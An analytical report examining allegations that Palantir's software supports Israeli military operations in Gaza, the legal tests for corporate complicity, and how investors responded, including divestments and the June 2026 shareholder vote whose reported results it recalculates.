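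Albanese writes that "the Israeli military has developed" these systems. She does not say that Palantir built them or supplied parts for them, though a hurried reader could easily think so because her paragraph turns next to Palantir. Bamford concedes that +972 does not name Palantir, and he says only that the systems "appear to fit into the same category" as its products.

Palantir says it did not provide the technology for Lavender or Gospel and has no involvement with either. It also says both systems existed before its partnership with the ministry. Their earlier existence doesn't rule out a later connection, since Gotham's purpose is to join up data from other systems, but the company also says it has no relationship to the programs "and their use". No published evidence contradicts this.

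Palantir ends its letter by calling Albanese's allegations "wholly false", but it never says plainly in the letter that Israel does not use its software to find or strike targets. In the passage Palantir quotes from her April letter, Albanese wrote that AIP supports target identification and that there were reasonable grounds to believe Israel was using it in Gaza. Palantir restated this as a claim that it provides "target identification and kinetic workflows" to the Israeli military ("kinetic" is military jargon for the use of force). It then restated it again, as a claim that it developed Lavender and Gospel, and denied this last version.

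AFSC argues that Palantir might power "Where's Daddy?" because the company's denial names only the other two systems, Lavender and Gospel. This is weak evidence, since leaving a system out of a denial doesn't amount to admitting involvement. Palantir discussed Lavender and Gospel because of the articles that the Resource Centre put to it in April 2025, and it repeated much the same wording a month later. Still, one more sentence would have closed the gap in the denial, and "Where's Daddy?" had been public knowledge for over a year when Palantir wrote to Albanese.

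In May 2024, someone at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, asked Peter Thiel about Lavender. He said he was not on top of all the details and that his "bias is to defer to Israel", according to Responsible Statecraft.

### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

Suppose that Israel used Palantir's software in operations that broke the law. Albanese's argument about the company's responsibility begins with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding but are the main international standard on the subject. Under the Principles a company may cause harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through its products or customers. The annex to her report sorts cases with three questions:

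1. Is there harm, or a conflict, connected to the company's activities or products?
2. Do the company's activities make that harm more likely?
3. Would those activities be enough to produce the harm by themselves?

A company that answers yes to all three causes the harm, and should stop and make amends. If it answers yes only to the first two, it contributes to the harm, and should end its own part, press its customer to limit the remaining harm, and help repair the damage. If it answers yes only to the first, it is linked to the harm, and should use whatever influence it has over the customer and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. A linked company that does nothing can become a contributor over time. In a war, companies should also check for these risks more thoroughly than usual.

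Albanese does not say which category Palantir belongs in. The company seems unlikely to be a cause, since Israel has its own aircraft, bombs and targeting systems. A direct link is much easier to argue, because command and control software is close to the use of force. The clearest example may be outside Gaza. Steinberger reports that Israel used Palantir's software in the pager attack in Lebanon, which UN experts called a "terrifying violation of international law".

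Palantir may not have contributed to abuses if Karp is right that precision spares civilians, but it did contribute if its software mainly let Israel strike more often. Neither side has established which is true. Albanese's annex also sets a lower bar, by which a company contributes if it "facilitated or enabled" an abuse. A supplier of operational software could meet that bar even if its product made each strike more accurate.

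Palantir says its work is consistent with the Guiding Principles and that it aims to "set the standard" for ethical software. It points to its checks on customers and how they use its products. Under Albanese's reading of the Principles, those checks are not a defence, because a company is judged by its effect on people and its response to that effect. The letters describe procedures but give no example of Palantir using its influence to change how Israel acted.

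### Knowledge and purpose

Falling short of the Guiding Principles is not a crime. Criminal complicity, as Albanese's annex sets it out, also requires that the help had a material effect on the crime and that the person giving it knew how the customer would use it. Prosecutors do not have to show that a supplier wanted the victims to die. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which can try executives but not companies, has a stricter rule for aiding a crime, under which the accused must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it.

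The Special Rapporteur cites Palantir's board meeting in Tel Aviv, held "in solidarity", and Karp's "mostly terrorists" answer. She calls both "indicative of executive-level knowledge and purpose" regarding Israel's unlawful use of force. She stops short of calling them proof, but they are still thin evidence for that conclusion.

The board meeting shows that Palantir's directors supported Israel in the war and wanted people to know it, but that support does not show that they intended any crimes Israel committed. The meeting also took place about two weeks before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) issued its first order in the genocide case against Israel.

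Karp's answer is better evidence of knowledge, since he seemed to accept that Palantir's technology had a part in killing Palestinians. But killing enemy fighters is lawful in war, and so are some civilian deaths if an army takes proper precautions and the expected harm is not excessive. Nothing he said shows he knew of a particular unlawful attack. His remark is also evidence against an unlawful purpose, since he claimed that the software helps kill terrorists.

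Albanese could make a stronger case about what Palantir's executives knew without citing either incident. By April 2025 the ICJ had issued several orders, the ICC had issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu, and journalists had described Lavender in detail. Albanese then put the allegations directly to the company in a letter. Executives who continued the work after that would struggle to claim that nobody had warned them.

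The larger gap is in the other half of the test. The Special Rapporteur's annex cites the Dutch prosecution of Frans van Anraat, a businessman who sold Iraq chemicals for poison gas. Prosecutors could show what he had sold and how Iraq used it, and the court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of the genocidal intent. Nobody has yet publicly connected a Palantir product to a specific unlawful strike in Gaza, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing that the products had any effect, let alone what Karp knew about it.

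### Has a court found genocide?

Palantir's objection that genocide is "contested and unadjudicated" still accurately describes the legal position. South Africa brought its case against Israel to the ICJ in December 2023. The judges have ordered Israel to take steps to protect Palestinians in Gaza, but those orders are provisional, and the court has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide. Albanese was more cautious in her letter, where she referred to actions "at serious risk of constituting genocide", than in her report, where she uses the word without qualification.

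In September 2025 the UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry concluded, as the Special Rapporteur had, that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejected the finding. The commission is not a court, but its conclusion makes it harder to dismiss the charge as one rapporteur's opinion.

The objection also addresses only part of the case. Complicity in war crimes does not require genocide, and the Guiding Principles apply to serious harm whatever its legal name. Albanese separately argues that companies should withdraw from any dealings connected with Israel's presence in the occupied territory, because the ICJ's advisory opinion of July 2024 found that presence unlawful. The opinion was addressed to states and the UN. Albanese extends it to companies, and her argument would apply to many more of them than Palantir.

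### Reactions to the report

Albanese called on states to impose a full arms embargo on Israel, including technology with both civilian and military uses, and asked the ICC and national courts to investigate company executives. In *New UN report*, SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, welcomed her findings as "groundbreaking". SOMO says the report draws on years of research by itself and partners including Who Profits, so it is not a neutral judge of the findings.

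Israel's mission in Geneva called the report legally groundless and defamatory. On 9 July 2025, a week after the report's date, the United States imposed sanctions on Albanese. Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited her support for ICC action against Americans and Israelis, and complained that she had sent threatening letters to major American companies. Palantir had received one of her letters that April. The company told her that the letter served only to express "personal, partisan opinions" and that it was dismayed to see UN functions used in this way.

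## How investors responded, from Storebrand's sale to the 2026 shareholder vote

Since January 2024, some shareholders worried about Palantir's work have sold their shares, some have kept them and pressed for change, and others have kept them and done nothing. Most of the investors who gave reasons in 2026 cited US immigration enforcement or risk in general, and few mentioned Israel.

### Sell, press or hold

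An investor that sells its shares stops profiting from work it considers wrong. If it also explains why, as funds do when they announce an exclusion, it may embarrass the company and prompt other investors to reconsider their holdings. But selling takes no money from Palantir, because someone else buys the shares. The seller also gives up its vote.

Sister Susan Francois would rather her Catholic order keep its Palantir shares and argue with the company than sell. The order, the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, filed one of the 2026 shareholder proposals. "We're investors, but we're also Catholics," she told Global Sisters Report (2026), and she called it a moral and business imperative to raise the question when a company's risks also harm people. She also asked why the sisters would want to make money from companies that harm the vulnerable, which is an argument for selling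 unless the company might listen to them.

Other investors think a fund's first duty is to returns. The Dutch columnist Han de Jong (2026), in *ABP heeft zich een cultuur aangemeten waarin duurzaamheid belangrijker is dan rendement*, complained that the manager of Dutch pension money paid too much attention to sustainability and too little to the returns that fund most of each pension. Palantir is a good example for his side because its shares rose about tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before its annual meeting.

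A duty to savers doesn't rule out acting, however. In *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) told parliament that pension funds must invest in their members' interest and that they weigh ethical aspects among other factors. Controversy can also lead a company to lose contracts. New York State's pension fund gave this as a reason for concern about companies tied to immigration enforcement, though Palantir's share price so far provides little evidence for it.

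Many funds hold Palantir because they track an index, and they buy more of a company as it grows. Their savers may not know they are invested in it. Clive Lewis, a British Labour MP campaigning on the issue, told The Nerve that up to one in three UK savers might be financing Palantir's expansion.

### Storebrand's exclusion

Storebrand Asset Management, a Norwegian firm that manages about 1 trillion crowns ($92 billion), has screened companies for links to the occupation of Palestinian territory since 2009. Its *Occupied Palestinian Territories* (2024) explains that the firm first tries to influence a company and excludes it as a last resort. The firm treats surveillance equipment at checkpoints as one of the most serious kinds of involvement. By the end of 2023 it had excluded 23 companies on these grounds.

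Storebrand first wrote to Palantir in April 2024. Palantir did not reply to that letter or to the follow-ups, and Storebrand excluded the company in the third quarter. Storebrand Asset Management's *Sustainable Investment Review Q3 2024* (2024) disclosed the decision on 23 October. A spokesperson told Reuters that the stake had been worth about 262 million crowns ($24 million), in a story Asharq Al-Awsat published as *Thiel's Palantir Dumped by Norwegian Investor over Work for Israel*. The stake was less than 0.03 per cent of the money Storebrand managed.

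Storebrand said it sold its shares because of Palantir's "sales of products and services to Israel for use in occupied Palestinian territories". It said its analysis indicated that these products and services included AI-based predictive policing systems, used to arrest likely "lone wolf" attackers in advance. It also said the decision followed the Norwegian government's advice of 7 March 2024, which warned businesses that economic activity in Israeli settlements could involve them in violations of international law. But Storebrand did not say that Palantir worked in the settlements, so the advice explains its caution better than its choice of Palantir.

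The predictive policing claim is weakly supported. Storebrand cited no source for it, and Palantir denied it outright seven months later. Storebrand also wrote that the Israeli database drew on credit card reports, mental health diagnoses and prison visits, a much longer list than the personal details Haaretz described in 2017. Some of that list may come from accounts of Palantir's police work in the United States. Palantir could have challenged these claims in April 2024 by answering the letter.

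Storebrand's stated reason for the sale concerns surveillance in the occupied territories, not the supply of software for the war. Its explanation does not mention the January 2024 agreement, which Reuters added as background. Storebrand had begun that year's screening at the end of 2023, before the partnership was announced, though the news may still have drawn its attention to Palantir.

Palantir's shares rose nearly 3 per cent on the Friday after the disclosure. The Israeli newspaper Globes asked, in *Norwegian firm disinvests from Palantir over Israel ties*, why a fund with ethical criteria had bought into a long-standing US military contractor. The question is fair, though Storebrand objected to a particular use of the products. Palantir's shares more than doubled in 2025, so by the end of that year the sale had cost Storebrand at least $30 million in missed gains, a trivial sum for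 a manager of its size.

### ABP and the other sellers

ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and the largest in the Netherlands, sold a much bigger stake. In January 2026 the investigative website Follow the Money reported that ABP had €825 million invested in Palantir. The press reported the sale on 2 April, and a spokesman confirmed it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch civil service pension fund has ditched its Palantir stake* (2026). The sale price is not public.

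The spokesman said that ABP wants to invest in a "financially and socially responsible" way and weighs returns, risk, costs and sustainability. He did not mention Israel, immigration or any particular Palantir contract, but DutchNews.nl noted that both the US immigration agency ICE and the Israeli army used the company's technology. In January, Erasmus Magazine's *Pension fund ABP dumped US government bonds* described Palantir as a company said to help pursue immigrants in the United States. The member of parliament who questioned Aerdts assumed that ABP had sold its stake over human rights, but Aerdts declined to judge the decision.

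Concern about Israel may well have influenced ABP's decision. In 2025 the fund had sold its shares in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel uses to demolish Palestinian homes. But ABP's statement was general, and it would also be consistent with wanting to take a profit after a steep rise and avoid an argument with its members.

The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds* lists other sales in early 2026. The Belgian firm Argenta reportedly removed Palantir from all its funds, and KBC and Degroof Petercam removed it from their sustainable ones. Cardano, an investment manager, cut its holding by 89 per cent after reclassifying some companies under its sustainability rules. In the list, only Storebrand names Israel as its reason for selling.

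### Norway's wealth fund

Unlike Storebrand, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $2.3 trillion sovereign wealth fund, bought more Palantir shares. Its stake grew from $427.5 million to $5.15 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to CIO's *Norges Bank Takes Major Palantir Position Amid Suspension of Council on Ethics*. In the same quarter, Norway's parliament stopped the fund's ethics council from recommending exclusions until 15 October 2026. The fund's share purchases largely follow a global index, so the timing, though it looks bad, does not show that one caused the other.

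With the ethics council suspended, the obvious alternative was to press the company. In May 2026 Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) told the Business and Human Rights Centre that it would "continue to engage with the company". It then backed all three shareholder proposals at Palantir's June meeting. This was unusual. In 2025 it followed boards' recommendations on 94 per cent of resolutions across all its companies and supported only 23 per cent of sustainability proposals, according to a Bloomberg report in ThePrint, *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026).

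In its published explanation, the fund said it supports reasonable proposals when a company discloses less than a financial investor needs. The explanation did not mention Israel. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's voting record, the fund also voted to re-elect every director, including Karp and Thiel, so it wanted more information from Palantir's leaders and was not trying to remove them.

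### The proposals of June 2026

Two of the three proposals concerned human rights, and the third political spending. In Proposal 4, the Presbyterian Church (USA) and its co-filers asked for an independent report on how Palantir checks whether customers' use of its defence products contributes to abuses in conflict zones. The proposal says that Palantir provides predictive policing systems to Israeli forces for surveillance in the West Bank, and that this exposes the company to allegations of profiting from Israel's war and occupation. The footnote for the policing claim cites the Reuters story about Storebrand, so the proposal relies on a claim that Storebrand made without citing a source.

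The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace filed Proposal 5, which asked Palantir to publish a human rights impact assessment, a study of how its products affect or could affect people's rights. Their examples were US immigration enforcement, health data, policing and the merging of government databases. They did not mention Israel, and neither proposal mentioned the January 2024 agreement.

The politics around the meeting were also mostly American. In February the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026) asked for a review of the company's work for the Department of Homeland Security. On 3 June, half an hour before the meeting, Catholic sisters, investors and immigrant rights activists rallied outside Palantir's New York office. Make the Road, an immigrant advocacy group, organised the rally. The meeting took place online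 and lasted less than 20 minutes.

Palantir's board opposed both proposals. It said they repeated falsehoods, that the company already checks its customers, and that an outside assessor could not examine confidential or classified work without making Palantir break its contracts or the law. The sisters' partner organisation, Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), replied that confidentiality may limit what a company publishes but does not excuse it from doing the assessment.

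Proposal 5 concerns effects on people and would require some account of what customers do, so secrecy is a serious obstacle to it. Secrecy is a weaker objection to Proposal 4, because Palantir could explain who reviews a military customer, what would lead it to refuse one and how often it has done so without revealing any customer's data. The board gave one example of refusal, government agencies in China. But refusing a rival of the United States fits what Karp has always said about taking the West's side, so it shows little about how Palantir treats an ally accused of abuses.

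The board also wrote that legal and ethical constraints limit the company's ability to monitor how customers use its products, even though the company lists reviewing new uses among its safeguards.

On Israel, the board's statement differs from Palantir's 2025 letters in two ways. The board denied responsibility for "automated targeting systems" allegedly used in Gaza without naming any, so its denial appears to cover "Where's Daddy?", which the earlier denials left out. Its assurance about predictive policing is weaker than the earlier one. Palantir had told Albanese that it had never supported the practice anywhere, but the board said only that the company "does not currently" offer such tools to "our law enforcement customers", which does not rule out having offered them in the past or offering them to armies and intelligence services.

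### Counting the vote

All three proposals failed, as expected, because Palantir's founders, Karp, Thiel and Stephen Cohen, have almost half the votes, though they own only about 7 per cent of the company's shares. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. The founders also hold Class F shares, whose number of votes varies. At each vote on a shareholder proposal, Palantir takes 49.999999 per cent of the votes present, subtracts those the founders already have through their other shares, and gives Class F the difference. If the founders oppose a proposal, it needs practically every other vote to pass.

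Proposal 5 won 12.47 per cent of the vote, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, a record kept by PRI, a responsible-investment network. Investor Advocates for Social Justice put the official figure at 13 per cent, but said support rose to 56 per cent when insiders' votes were excluded, and called this a "resounding victory".

These figures are inconsistent. If 100 votes were present, the founders had 50 and everyone else had 50. If the founders voted against, the 12.5 votes in favour were 25 per cent of the other 50. For the 56 per cent figure to be right, insiders would need about 78 of the 100 votes, but other directors and executives add only about one vote to the founders' 50. The founders' share can rise above half if turnout among other shareholders is very low, but that turnout would have to fall to about 13 per cent to produce the supporters' result.

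The mistake probably comes from the table of insiders' holdings that the campaigners used. It lists 157.1 million Class B shares for directors and executives, although only 100.2 million existed. The excess comes from 57.5 million options and 2 million unvested stock awards, which carry no votes but must be included under US rules. At ten votes a share, the campaigners would have subtracted about 595 million votes that nobody could cast, and so undercounted the votes held by outside shareholders.

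If about half of the outside votes were cast, this error alone raises the figure from 26 to 56 per cent. The totals below, in millions of votes, are reconstructed from the published percentages and the proxy statement.

| | Counting only shares that could vote | Also counting options and unvested awards |
|---|---|---|
| All votes present | 2,285 | 2,285 |
| Insider votes removed | 1,180 | 1,775 |
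| Votes left | 1,105 | 510 |
| Votes in favour | 285 | 285 |
| Support outside the company | 26% | 56% |

So about a quarter of the outside vote supported the sisters, not the majority that the campaign announced. That is still a notable protest, with backing from the Norwegian fund, New York City's pension plans, the Californian pension fund CalPERS and the British manager L&G. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode, which run large index funds, together own over 22 per cent of Palantir, but Investor Advocates for Social Justice had no conclusive evidence of how they voted.

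### What changed at Palantir

Neither the sales nor the vote has led to any known change in Palantir's work for Israel. The company did not publish an impact assessment or commission the independent report. Its shares fell 5.76 per cent on the day of the meeting, and the Business and Human Rights Centre quotes an industry report that links the fall to the failed proposals. That explanation is hard to believe, since investors already knew the founders could block the proposals.

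The proposals did get the board to answer questions about Israel in a formal document, which Storebrand had failed to do with its letters. That statement is more useful to outsiders than Palantir's silence in 2024, though it mainly shows where the denials are broad and where they are narrow.

In October 2026 the sisters filed their proposal for an impact assessment again, this time citing attacks on civilians in Gaza and the killing of 123 children in military attacks in Iran. Other shareholders have until 25 December to join them. If the proposal reaches a vote at the 2027 meeting, the founders will still be able to defeat it unless Palantir changes its share structure.
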